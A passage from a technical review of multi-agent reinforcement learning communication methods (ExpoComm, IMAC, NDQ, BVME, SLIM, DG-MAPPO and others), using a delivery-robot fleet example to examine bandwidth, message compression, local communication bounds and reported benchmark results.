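where the messages are rescaled to length 1 and τ is 0.07. The sum covers mⱼ and 20 messages from times further away than the graph's diameter. If all 21 are equally similar to mᵢ, the loss is ln 21, or about 3.04. If the similarity is 0.9 for mⱼ and 0.5 for the rest, the loss falls to about 0.06. To achieve this, two agents far apart on the ring must build nearly the same picture of the current situation.

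In the tests, agents without memory did worse, especially in a pursuit game where events depend strongly on what happened just before. Without the auxiliary loss, messages could even harm the agents' decisions.

### Results on infrastructure maintenance

Li and colleagues tested ExpoComm in twelve scenarios with 20 to 100 agents, and the one-peer version did best in most of them. Half the scenarios simulate the upkeep of a large structure. Each agent looks after one component and at each step inspects it, repairs it or does nothing. The team tries to keep the risk of failure low without spending too much.

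Scores are percentage improvements over an expert's rule of thumb. With 50 components that deteriorate in a correlated way, the rule's reward was −211.0, so a score of 43.8 means a reward of about −118.5. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. QMIX agents do not communicate. The random-graph version of ExpoComm replaces the ring pattern with a random graph, with one message per agent, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

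| Task | QMIX | Random graph | One-peer | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 components, uncorrelated | 26.4 (3.4) | 24.9 (3.8) | 27.3 (2.3) | 28.3 (2.5) |
| 50 components, correlated | 24.8 (4.2) | 34.6 (9.7) | 43.8 (6.3) | 40.0 (3.2) |
| 50 components, offshore wind | 62.5 (3.5) | 63.0 (3.0) | 64.7 (0.3) | 65.2 (0.5) |
| 100 components, uncorrelated | 12.9 (6.9) | 21.9 (6.0) | 27.3 (13.3) | 27.8 (5.7) |
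| 100 components, correlated | −40.2 (96.4) | −65.1 (65.1) | 19.2 (23.9) | 17.3 (22.7) |
| 100 components, offshore wind | 65.6 (0.5) | 66.7 (0.5) | 65.3 (1.3) | 66.2 (0.4) |

One-peer communication helped most clearly with 50 correlated components, raising the score from 24.8 to 43.8. If components deteriorate together, inspecting one gives information about the others, so a message can change what a distant agent should do. That message is mostly irrelevant if they deteriorate independently, and communication then added only 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. In the delivery fleet, robot 12 can't infer its own battery level from robot 88's, but a report of black ice from robot 88 could matter to every robot in the city.

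The results for 100 components are harder to interpret. In the correlated task, QMIX's standard deviation was 96.4, so five runs are too few to establish the size of the gain. Communication brought no real gain on the offshore wind farm. In the uncorrelated task, the static graph scored about 15 points more than QMIX, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. The agents may be using messages to coordinate the timing of their repairs, or the auxiliary loss may make a large team easier to train. Li and colleagues removed the memory and the auxiliary loss in separate tests, but did not remove the messages while keeping both, which would have separated these explanations.

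The random graph gives some idea of how much the ring pattern contributes. In the correlated task with 50 components, it achieved about half of the one-peer version's gain over QMIX. CommNet, which uses all-to-all communication, did no better there, scoring 26.1, and it scored −82.8 with 100 components. This fits the view that agents can receive too much information, but CommNet differs from ExpoComm in more than its graph. In the pursuit game, the two performed about equally well.

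### Moving to a larger team without retraining

With ExpoComm, the communication pairs don't have to be relearned when the team grows. A company that went from 64 robots to 100 would extend the ring and add a jump of 64. In the one-peer version, each robot would still receive one message per step, so its network's input would stay the same size.

Li and colleagues tested this in Battle, a game between two teams on a grid. They trained each method with a small team, used it to control a larger one without further training, and had each pair of methods play 200 games. ExpoComm and the random graph both transferred well, and ExpoComm did better when agents could send only one message. They left out CommFormer because its learned links don't carry over to another team size. The random graph's success suggests that much of the transfer comes from training messages to describe the whole situation,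 as Li and colleagues also propose. However, the evidence comes from a single game.

### Objections to a fixed pattern

The main objection is that the ring connects robots without regard to which ones need each other's information. Suppose robots 12 and 40 are approaching opposite ends of the narrow footbridge. Robot 12 is 72 places ahead of robot 40 on a ring of 100, and 72 is 64 + 8. A direct message from robot 40 would take one step, but in the static version it takes two. In the one-peer version the message must wait for both jumps to come up in the cycle, which takes four to seven steps depending on when it is sent. Seven steps take 0.7 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels about a metre in that time.

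Li and colleagues acknowledge that ExpoComm ignores differences between agents and the structure of the environment, and may do poorly where particular agents need to communicate with each other. When Vora and colleagues retested both versions in Battle, the static version did worse than the one-peer version. Choosing links by physical distance would suit the footbridge better, but the maintenance task doesn't involve physical positions.

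The relayed messages also have to compress information from the whole team. A running message of 64 32-bit numbers holds 2,048 bits, or about 20 bits for each of 100 robots. Giving one robot's position to the nearest metre in a city ten kilometres across takes 28 bits, so the message could not list every robot's position, let alone what each has seen. It can hold a summary, such as which districts are congested. A summary suits decisions that depend on the overall situation better than decisions that depend on a particular robot.

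As with SCoUT, the saving in traffic disappears when all the robots share one radio channel. The one-peer version would make as many transmissions as plain broadcasting and take seven steps to spread information that a broadcast delivers in one. Its only advantage would be that each robot would read one message instead of 99.

The fixed pattern has an advantage over learned recipients when many agents send messages at once. Each robot in the one-peer version sends one message and receives one, so no robot gets more messages than it can handle, whereas SCoUT's agents could all write to the same teammate. A broken robot also does limited damage. If robot 1 in the team of eight fails, robot 0's information reaches only robots 2, 4 and 6 in the first three steps, but the next jump of 1 carries it to robots 3, 5 and 7.

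## Sending shorter messages

A sparse graph reduces the number of messages, but each one can still be long. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single large message can fill a channel even when only two agents are communicating. It favours limiting the content of messages over limiting which agents may send them. Under this approach, the delivery fleet could keep all-to-all communication if each robot sent, for example, 16 numbers of 8 bits instead of 64 numbers of 32 bits. This would shrink each message from 2,048 bits to 128, a factor of 16.

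Deleting three quarters of the numbers in a message might remove the ones that matter, so most methods train the agents to identify which information is worth including.

### Charging for information

The information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards a message for being useful and charges for the information it carries. In IMAC, the method of Wang and colleagues, each agent learns to maximise

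E[Q] − λ I(H; M).

E[Q] is the expected future reward, H is everything the sender has just observed and heard, M is its message, and λ is the penalty per unit of information. The mutual information I(H; M) measures how much a receiver could learn about H from M.

Suppose the footbridge can be in eight equally likely conditions, four passable and four not. A message that names the exact condition carries 3 bits, and one that says only "passable" or "blocked" carries 1 bit. If the exact report adds 10 to the expected reward and the short one adds 9.5, the best choice depends on λ:

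| Price per bit | Exact report | Short report | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 | −0.5 | 0 |

The mutual information is hard to calculate because it depends on how often the agent would send each message across all possible situations. IMAC instead penalises an upper bound on it. The sender's network outputs a normal distribution, and the message is a random sample from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (which I2C uses to compare policies) between this distribution and a fixed reference distribution. If the sender produced the reference distribution whatever it observed, the penalty would be zero and its messages would carry no information.

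IMAC did best with moderate compression in a task where agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. Stronger compression removed useful information, while weaker compression left in noise that slowed learning.

### NDQ and variance-based control

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) introduced NDQ, which rewards a message for reducing uncertainty about the receiver's best action and penalises its entropy, a measure of how varied the messages are. Useless entries in a message end up near zero, and the agents drop them. In StarCraft II battles, the team could drop 80% of its messages with little effect on its win rate, but dropping all of them cut the win rate sharply.

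A small test with three sensors in a row shows how little a message may need to contain. Finding a target takes two sensors, and each scan costs 5. A target worth 20 is always in the first area, and one worth 30 is in the second area half the time. Sensor 1 can't see the second area, so without communication it scans the first area even when sensor 2 is scanning the second. The team then earns 12.5 per step on average, against 15 with perfect coordination. Under NDQ with a suitable penalty, sensor 3 learned to send sensor 1 a single number indicating whether the second target was present, and the sensors stopped sending other messages.

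In *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019), each message holds one number per possible action, and the receiver adds these numbers to its own scores for those actions. If all the numbers are equal, the message can't change the receiver's choice. Training therefore penalises variance among the numbers, so that only influential messages keep a high variance. During execution, an agent requests messages only if its two best actions have similar scores, and teammates reply only if their messages have high variance. In StarCraft II battles, this method used 2 to 10 times less communication than other methods.

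### Learning how precise to be

NDQ's remaining entries are still real numbers, and researchers usually send those at 32 bits each. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, train agents to choose the precision as well. The sender adds a little random noise to each number z, divides by a step size δ and rounds to a whole number. The receiver reverses these steps, subtracting the same noise, which it can reproduce because both agents run synchronised random number generators. Training charges about

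log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

bits for each number. With δ = 1, a zero is free, 3.5 costs 3 bits and 127.5 costs 8 bits.

In a toy task, a speaker had to tell a listener which cell of an 8 × 8 grid to walk to. The listener always reached the destination. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common destination, which came up in 51.5% of episodes, and about 16 bits for the rarest, which came up in 0.3%.

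Kapoor and colleagues also added the method to IC3Net, TarMAC, MAGIC and the communication version of G2ANet. It typically cut traffic more than tenfold while the agents did as well or better, though in a few cases they did slightly worse. Learned precision usually beat rounding every number to the same number of bits, with exceptions such as the hardest road-junction map, where TarMAC with fixed rounding was competitive.

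### BVME: a bottleneck under a hard size limit

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose message vectors have a strict size limit, set as a fraction of the observation's length. For example, if an observation has 82 numbers, a ratio of 0.05 limits the message to four numbers.

Their method, BVME, builds on GACG, which learns a sparse communication graph. After the graph layers, two small networks turn each agent's vector into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the message. During training, the agent draws each number at random from the corresponding bell curve and chooses its action using the result. Each number costs

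½ [ (σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²) ],

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of a reference distribution centred on zero. A number with μ = 5 and σ = 1 costs 12.5 if σ₀ is 1, and about 1,297 if σ₀ is 0.1. A small σ₀ therefore makes it expensive to send anything far from zero. After training, agents use the means and drop the noise.

The noise matters during training because it hides small differences, so an agent has to accept a penalty to make an important difference large. Duan and colleagues also trained a version that kept the penalty but gave the exact mean to the network that scores actions. This lowered the win rate from about 88% to 82% in one StarCraft II battle and from 80% to 72% in another.

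The main comparison sets BVME with short messages against GACG with a ratio of 0.30:

| Method | Ratio | Reduction in numbers | Wins, 8 units against 8 | Wins, 8 units against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | 0.30 | none | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| BVME | 0.10 | 67% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| BVME | 0.075 | 75% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| BVME | 0.05 | 83% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

The team with the shortest messages did best. However, changing σ₀ and the weight of the penalty moved BVME's win rates by 6 to 10 points, more than the gain of about 5 points in the table. The best settings also differed between the two battles.

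Duan and colleagues describe a U-shaped sensitivity to bandwidth in BVME's lead over GACG, measured over the whole of training with both methods using the same ratio. In the battle against nine, BVME led clearly at the smallest ratio, fell slightly behind at 0.125 and 0.15, and led again with longer messages. In the other battle, it led at every ratio.

BVME helped much less in DICG, where every agent hears every other. At a ratio of 0.05, DICG won 86% of the even battles with or without BVME, and BVME raised its win rate in the others from 80% to 82%. DICG without BVME thus did about as well with short messages as the sparse GACG did with messages six times as long. This supports keeping wide communication and shortening the messages, at least for teams of eight.

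The 67–83% reduction applies to the vector each agent uses to choose its action. The two graph layers before it are 128 numbers wide. If real robots exchanged messages before each layer, the second exchange would carry 128 numbers per link, so the table doesn't give the saving in radio traffic.

### A codebook of sixteen messages

Vector quantization replaces a whole vector with the closest entry in a shared list, called a codebook, and sends only that entry's number. Suppose the codebook's four entries are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). An agent with the vector (3.2, 0.5) sends "2", which takes two bits, and the receiver looks up (4, 0).

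*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses a codebook of 16 entries with 64 numbers each. An agent's message is one of 16 symbols, so it takes 4 bits instead of 2,048. The codebook takes up about 4 kilobytes on each agent.

Rounding a message vector to the nearest codebook entry blocks the error signals that training needs, so the algorithm passes them back as if no rounding had happened. The entries move gradually towards the vectors that agents assign to them. The algorithm also applies an information-bottleneck penalty to each vector before rounding, and a gate controls whether the agent sends a message.

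Farooq and Iqbal tested the method with four agents searching for targets on a 20 × 20 grid, each with a 5 × 5 view.

| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Codebook, random gate | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed sending schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Information bottleneck, continuous messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
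| Codebook, bottleneck and learned gate | 38.8% | 800 |

The full-observation agents' success rate rose to 36.1% when their network was enlarged to match the codebook agents', leaving the codebook agents less than three points ahead. The random gate performed poorly, which suggests that the timing of messages mattered a good deal.

The 71% saving in bits is harder to interpret because the full-observation agents must already have used a very compact encoding. At 32 bits per number, their 2,800 bits would hold only about 88 numbers, or 22 per agent for a whole episode, which is less than one 5 × 5 view. The saving is therefore weak evidence about teams that send 64-number vectors. Farooq and Iqbal also acknowledge that they tested only one synthetic task.

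Sixteen symbols also limit what agents can say. The trained symbols fell into four rough groups: target found, obstacle, request for coordination and status update. A delivery robot could use one symbol to report black ice, but it would need more bits to say which of several thousand streets is icy.

### Separating the message from the policy

In many communication methods, including CommNet, an agent's message is its hidden state, the same vector it uses to choose its action. Shortening the message therefore also leaves the agent less room to process its own observation. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil et al., 2026) introduces SLIM, a method that separates the message from the vector used to choose actions. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector and passes that vector unchanged to its policy. A second network compresses a copy of the vector into a short message,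 which the agent broadcasts. Each receiver uses attention to combine the messages into one vector, which its policy reads alongside its own observation vector. This all happens within one time step.

TarMAC also keeps a separate message, but its agents use each message one step after it is sent. SLIM agents can also store every past message, labelled with its sender and time, and apply attention to the whole record. This helps when an old message is still useful, such as a teammate's report that it found no prey in a corner.

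To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues give each the same budget, which is the fraction of the team an agent sends to, multiplied by the number of rounds per step and by how many numbers each message contains. Sending 64 numbers to everyone once uses a budget of 64, as does sending 64 numbers to half the team twice.

With a budget of 64 numbers per message, SLIM matched or beat CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and CommFormer on every task. On the medium hunting grid, it caught the prey in 12.6 steps, compared with 14.1 for CommFormer and 24.8 for CommNet. Canesse and colleagues also retrained the methods with smaller budgets, down to one number per message. The others generally lost much more performance than SLIM, which still needed only 13.1 steps to catch the prey with a budget of eight. In a navigation task with 20 agents that couldn't see each other, SLIM earned a reward of 0.95 and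 TarMAC earned 0.02.

These results suggest that some of the damage blamed on short messages comes from compressing the policy. But storing past messages would be a problem for the fleet, because after a one-hour shift each of the 100 robots would hold 3.6 million messages and have to search them ten times a second. Canesse and colleagues suggest keeping only recent messages or compressing the record. Their communication budget also counts only the numbers sent and leaves out packet headers, rounding and competition for the channel.

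### The curve keeps its shape

If the network delivers a separate copy of each message, the fleet's traffic falls by the same factor at every team size:

| Agents | 64 numbers of 32 bits | 16 numbers of 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 Mbit/s | 0.12 Mbit/s |
| 100 | 203 Mbit/s | 12.7 Mbit/s |
| 400 | 3,269 Mbit/s | 204 Mbit/s |
| 1,000 | 20,460 Mbit/s | 1,279 Mbit/s |

Traffic still grows with the square of the number of robots, so making messages 16 times shorter allows a team only four times as large. With short messages, 400 robots use as much bandwidth as 100 robots with long ones. To keep traffic at 203 Mbit/s with 1,000 robots, messages would have to be about 20 bits long. On a shared radio channel, traffic grows only in proportion to the number of robots, so the same reduction in message length allows 16 times as many robots.

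Farooq and Iqbal's figures seem to show slower growth, but they include each message only once, however many agents receive it. As the team grew from two agents to eight, the bits per episode rose from 421 to 2,101, or about fivefold. With a separate copy for each teammate, the total would rise to about 14,700 bits, or about 35-fold.

Packet headers reduce the saving further. With the common internet protocols IPv4 and UDP, each packet starts with at least 224 bits of addresses and control data. The fleet's packets would shrink from 2,272 bits to 352, a factor of 6.5 instead of 16. Even a 4-bit symbol would shrink them by a factor of only about ten. Each robot must still receive 99 messages per step, so shortening them does little to reduce the delays from waiting for many senders.

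### A short message can hold a private fact

One bit indicating whether a customer is at home is probably more sensitive than 2,048 bits about the pavement. The information bottleneck keeps whatever helps the team earn its reward, however sensitive it is, so if teammates plan better routes when they know that a house is empty, training will tend to preserve that fact.

Nearly empty messages can also reveal information. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, the speaker used an average of a quarter of a bit to communicate the most common destination, and the listener could still identify it. Anyone else who had learned the code could have done the same.

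Keeping the average information per message low does not protect every customer. Suppose one parcel in a thousand contains urgent medicine, and a robot carrying one raises a flag so that others give way. The flag carries only about 0.011 bits of information on average, because it is almost always off. When it is on, all 99 other robots learn that this customer is getting urgent medicine. Differential privacy is stricter because it covers every record, however rare.

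## Exchanging information with neighbours only

Under all-to-all communication, even a very short message goes to every agent. Advocates of local communication want agents to send most messages only to their neighbours, because they think most of what matters to an agent happens nearby. A robot that brakes on a busy pavement affects the robot behind it almost at once but may never affect one five kilometres away.

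In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue for local communication in traffic lights, power grids and water networks. In their main example, each road junction has a learning agent that observes its own queues and exchanges information with nearby junctions, so no central controller has to collect data from the whole city. If a junction or link fails, the neighbouring junctions can carry on with the information they still have. In a power grid, substations can coordinate without sharing all their operating data, which may be sensitive.

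### One hop per step

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved a theorem that formalises this intuition in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. In their model, each agent on a graph has its own state, such as the length of a queue. An agent's next state depends on its action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Its policy uses only its own state. Each agent earns a reward between 0 and some maximum r, and the team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards.

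In this model, an effect travels at most one hop per step. A change at robot D on the street A – B – C – D – E can affect C after one step, B after two and A after three. A's expected rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 therefore stay the same, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces any difference at step 3 to 73% of its size.

The general proof has the same structure. Suppose agent i takes account of every agent within κ hops, and the starting states and actions of all other agents change in any way.

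1. Up to step κ, agent i's expected rewards don't change, because no effect has had time to arrive.
2. From step κ + 1 on, its expected reward can change by at most r per step.
3. With discounting, these changes add up to at most rγ^(κ+1) + rγ^(κ+2) + …, which equals rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

Ignoring everyone beyond κ hops therefore changes an agent's long-run value (its expected total of discounted rewards) by at most cρ^(κ+1), where c = r/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. The constant c is also the largest value an agent can have, since it is the discounted total of earning r at every step. The bound is thus a fraction γ^(κ+1) of that maximum.

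### How much the bound guarantees

| Hops taken into account (κ) | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 49% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% | 94% |
| 10 | 2% | 31% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 11% | 81% |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a radius κ of 20 hops, the error bound is about 1.1 times the largest reward, and the largest possible value is 10 times that reward. So even an agent that takes account of everyone within 20 hops could misjudge its value by about a tenth of the maximum. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, 841 agents lie within 20 hops, so a fleet of 100 would save nothing. A team of 100,000 would save a great deal, because the neighbourhood doesn't grow with the team.

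The guarantee is very weak at γ = 0.99, the value in the delivery example. Even if all 100 robots stood in single file and the first ignored only the last, the bound would be 37% of the maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using information only from direct neighbours, since the error could be as large as 81% of the maximum even at γ = 0.9.

These figures are worst cases, since the proof allows for every reward after step κ switching between zero and the maximum. In many systems, the effect of the starting conditions fades faster. Qu and colleagues prove that if this effect on each agent shrinks by a factor μ at every step, the decay rate ρ falls from γ to γμ. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, ρ^(κ+1) at five hops falls from 53% to 0.8%, though the constant c also changes. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that this faster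 decay can make the approach usable when the discount factor is large. It also proves decay at rate γ for policies that use neighbours' states as well as the agent's own.

Without discounting, the influence of distant agents is not guaranteed to decay with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves this decay only when agents affect each other weakly enough. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may be restrictive, but they also find decay in many randomly generated problems.

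The Scalable Actor Critic algorithm gives each agent a table of values for every combination of states and actions within κ hops. The agents exchange data within that range during training and send nothing afterwards. In one test, eight agents stood in a line, each with two states and two actions, and γ was 0.7. Performance improved as κ rose, but only slightly beyond κ = 1. The gap to the best possible reward stopped shrinking after κ = 4. Table size may explain this, since a table has at most 64 entries with κ = 1, while the largest tables with κ = 4 cover all eight agents and have 65,536. In a simulated wireless network with 36 users, using direct neighbours' data also helped, and a second hop added little.

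These experiments support local learning more strongly than the bound does, but they are small and use a low discount factor. The bound limits only how much distant agents affect one agent's value while every policy stays fixed. It doesn't limit how much better the team could do if agents were told about distant events and acted on them. For example, a junction warned of a convoy five junctions away could clear its queue before the convoy arrived.

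### Averaging critics with neighbours

In Qu and colleagues' method, an agent may need data from several hops away during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, need only direct neighbours to communicate. Their agents have different rewards, and each sees only its own, but the team wants to maximise the average. Each agent keeps its own critic, which estimates the long-run average reward of the whole team. At each step, an agent:

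1. updates its critic using its own reward;
2. improves its policy using that critic;
3. sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours;
4. replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

The last step is called consensus. Suppose three robots, A, B and C, stand in a line in that order, and each robot's critic is a single number. A has learned 9 from its own rewards, and B and C have learned 0. Each robot gives a weight of one third to each neighbour and the rest to itself.

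| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 1.67 |

The numbers approach 3, the team average, even though A and C never communicate directly. The total stays at 9 because the weights are doubly stochastic, meaning that the weights each robot applies add up to 1, and so do the weights applied to each robot's number across the team. If each robot instead took an equal average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers, B would count for more than A or C because it has more links. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) assumes doubly stochastic weights in its convergence analysis. In its comparison for radio networks, consensus required agents to exchange fewer parameters than centrally trained methods did.

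Zhang and colleagues call their method fully decentralised, but they assume that every agent observes the global state and all agents' actions, and that only the rewards are local. A delivery robot would need to know the position, load and action of all 99 others before it could update its critic. The method removes the central learner but does not solve partial observability. Zhang and colleagues also say that it keeps rewards private, but whether it does depends on what someone could infer from the parameters.

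Sending parameters can also take far more bandwidth than sending messages. A critic for 100 robots with about 410,000 weights in its first layer would need 13 million bits per exchange for that layer alone, 6,400 times as many as a 2,048-bit message. To reduce this, the agents could average their parameters less often or use much smaller critics. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof covers only linear critics, which can be small.

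*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) shows how consensus links independent and central learning. If each agent gives all the weight to its own critic, the agents learn independently. If every agent weights all the team's critics equally, they all end up with the same critic, which amounts to central learning. The paper also proposes a softer version, in which each agent keeps its own critic but is penalised when that critic's parameters differ from those of its neighbours' critics.

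### Passing observations between neighbours

Other researchers let neighbours exchange information about what they observe. DGN, from *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), stacks graph layers, and each added layer lets an agent draw on information from further away. It outperformed earlier methods in several cooperative tasks. But all its agents share one set of network parameters, and Shaik and colleagues point out that this prevents fully distributed training.

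Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, applied the idea to traffic signals and to cars that adjust their speed together. In their NeurComm protocol, agents learn what to send to connected neighbours. They also introduced a spatial discount factor α, which multiplies a reward earned d hops away by α^d. With α = 0.9, an agent counts a reward five hops away at 59% of its value. This discount is a design choice, unlike the limit on distant influence derived in the decay theorem. A suitable α improved learning among agents that did not communicate, and NeurComm learned faster and controlled traffic better than earlier protocols.

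### DG-MAPPO: learning without a central critic

Shaik and colleagues' DG-MAPPO, published in 2026, removes both the central critic and the assumption that agents see the global state. It builds on MAPPO, a standard method that trains agents with a critic that uses the global state and then lets them act without communicating. DG-MAPPO's agents work as follows:

1. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector and sends it to its neighbours.
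2. It uses attention to combine its neighbours' vectors with its own and sends the result in the next round. The full version runs as many rounds as there are agents.
3. It joins the final vector to its own observation. This keeps a reliable record of what it saw itself, which helps early in training, when the vectors it receives mean little.
4. Its policy and its critic both use this joint input. It trains them on its own stored experience and the team's reward. If the agents have separate rewards, they first average them by consensus.

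If each agent trained its attention parameters independently, the vectors that agents relay would have no common meaning. Shaik and colleagues therefore have each agent average its attention parameters with those of its neighbours after each update, while keeping its own policy and critic. They also add a consensus loss that penalises differences between neighbours' final vectors.

DG-MAPPO relays information many times within one step, so it doesn't fit Qu and colleagues' model, where influence moves one hop per step. If the graph is connected, the full version lets every agent's action depend on every other agent's current observation. Its results therefore support using local links, but they don't show whether agents can do without distant information.

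### StarCraft results

Shaik and colleagues compared DG-MAPPO with three centrally trained methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and MAT-Dec. DG-MAPPO had the highest or joint-highest win rate in nine of the ten StarCraft II battles. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Battle | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units against 6 | 88.2 (6.2) | 77.5 (7.2) | 83.1 (4.6) | 88.7 (4.7) |
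| 6 units against 8 | 88.4 (5.7) | 76.2 (3.1) | 93.8 (4.7) | 95.0 (2.7) |
| Mixed team of 10 | 81.8 (10.1) | 88.8 (2.0) | 91.2 (5.3) | 98.9 (1.2) |
| 25 units against 25 | 100.0 (2.7) | 95.0 (2.0) | 86.9 (5.6) | 95.3 (3.1) |

The exception is the largest battle, where DG-MAPPO's win rate was 95.3% and MAPPO's was 100%. Shaik and colleagues describe DG-MAPPO as the first distributed method to match central training in teams of up to 25. In the largest battle, it did match HAPPO and clearly beat MAT-Dec.

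The comparison has two weaknesses. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' StarCraft figures from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in training time or set-up may account for some of the gaps. More importantly, DG-MAPPO agents communicate while they fight and MAPPO agents don't. The results therefore show that agents who communicate with their neighbours can match silent agents trained with a central critic, but not that distributed training is as good as central training when agents communicate in both cases.

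A second test cut the agents' sight and communication range from 9 units to 4 and varied the number of rounds:

| Battle | One round | Half as many rounds as agents | As many rounds as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units against 8 | 77.1 (7.6) | 83.7 (10.0) | 83.8 (7.7) |
| Mixed team of 10 | 90.6 (3.1) | 92.7 (3.6) | 93.1 (2.6) |

One round of messages came within seven points of full relaying, a gap smaller than the standard deviations. Even at this short range, though, agents had links to about half the team on average, so one round gave each agent a large share of the team's information. Most teammates were probably only two hops away. By contrast, if each of 100 robots in a city could reach four others, one round would give each robot information from only 4% of the team.

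Full relaying, which can only share what at least one agent has seen, also didn't make up for the shorter sight range. The team of six won 95.0% of battles at the longer range and 83.8% at the shorter one, even though it trained for twice as many steps at the shorter range.

Controlling a simulated running robot is a small task, but it tests local communication more strictly because the communication graph is sparse. The robot's six joints are separate agents, and each communicates only with the joints physically next to it. With one round of communication, the agents earned rewards comparable to those of centrally trained methods. They learned faster with three rounds and outperformed the central methods with six.

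Attention mattered most when communication was limited. With one round of communication, it beat a plain average of neighbours' vectors in all three battles that Shaik and colleagues examined. With more rounds, the plain average did just as well in two of the three battles. The consensus loss helped a great deal with six rounds and only slightly with one.

### What local training costs

Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training needs less communication than DG-MAPPO if every agent can reach the server directly. They argue that DG-MAPPO scales better when agents must relay their data to the server, but whether it does depends on the number of communication rounds. For 100 robots in a line, sending all the data to a server at one end takes 5,050 transmissions per step. DG-MAPPO takes 5,000 with 50 rounds and 100 with one round. Its agents must also keep communicating after training,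 when MAPPO's agents send nothing.

Sending the attention parameters adds to the traffic during training. Shaik and colleagues use hidden vectors of 128 numbers, so one attention layer has about 33,000 parameters. Sending these to a neighbour takes as much bandwidth as 257 rounds of messages, but the agents send them only when they update their networks.

Short links save energy, which matters for battery-powered robots. Shaik and colleagues note that transmission energy typically grows with distance raised to a power between two and four. Ten 100-metre hops therefore use between a tenth and a thousandth of the energy of a single one-kilometre transmission.

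### Critics that use only the nearest agents

A designer can also make only the critic local. MADDPG-K, Jensen and Goppelsroeder's faster version of MADDPG, limits each critic to its own agent and the k nearest teammates. The agents don't exchange messages when they act.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder tested MADDPG-K on the Spread task, keeping k at 2 while increasing the team from three agents to nine. With three agents, the critic still covered the whole team, and the results were almost identical to MADDPG's. MADDPG-K did better in larger teams. Its lead was largest at five agents and then shrank, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect MADDPG to overtake it at some larger size, when the missing information harms performance too much.

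These results suggest that a critic learns more easily without distant agents' data. MADDPG-K also lists teammates in order of distance, which might help by itself, but the tie at three agents makes this an unlikely explanation for its lead on Spread. The test favours local critics more than a real city would, because in the standard version of Spread each agent's observation already includes the positions of all its teammates, so even a critic with k = 2 has some information about everyone. In a second game, where agents had to hide their target from an opponent, the two methods performed about equally.

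### Listening to a random sample

A coordinator that needs only a summary of the team can observe a random sample of agents instead of the nearest ones. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a coordinator with n identical agents. At each step, the coordinator sees the states of k randomly chosen agents, while each agent sees its own state and the coordinator's.

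The coordinator and the agents take turns learning. The coordinator finds a good policy for a small system of k agents while the agents' shared policy stays fixed, and then the agents improve theirs while the coordinator's stays fixed. The algorithm accepts a new policy only if its estimated value is clearly higher.

Anand and Karmarkar prove that this process reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain much by changing alone. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the sample size. The sampling error in opinion polls shrinks at the same rate. If half the robots have low batteries, a sample of 25 typically misses the true share by about 10 percentage points, a sample of 100 by 5, and a sample of 400 by 2.5. The error is hardly different for a fleet of a thousand robots than for a fleet of a million.

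The rate is more informative than the guarantee, because the constants are very large. With γ = 0.9, ten possible agent states and ten coordinator actions, the guarantee for k = 100 allows a gain of about 278 times the largest reward. No policy can earn more than ten times the largest reward, so the guarantee is uninformative until k exceeds about 85,000.

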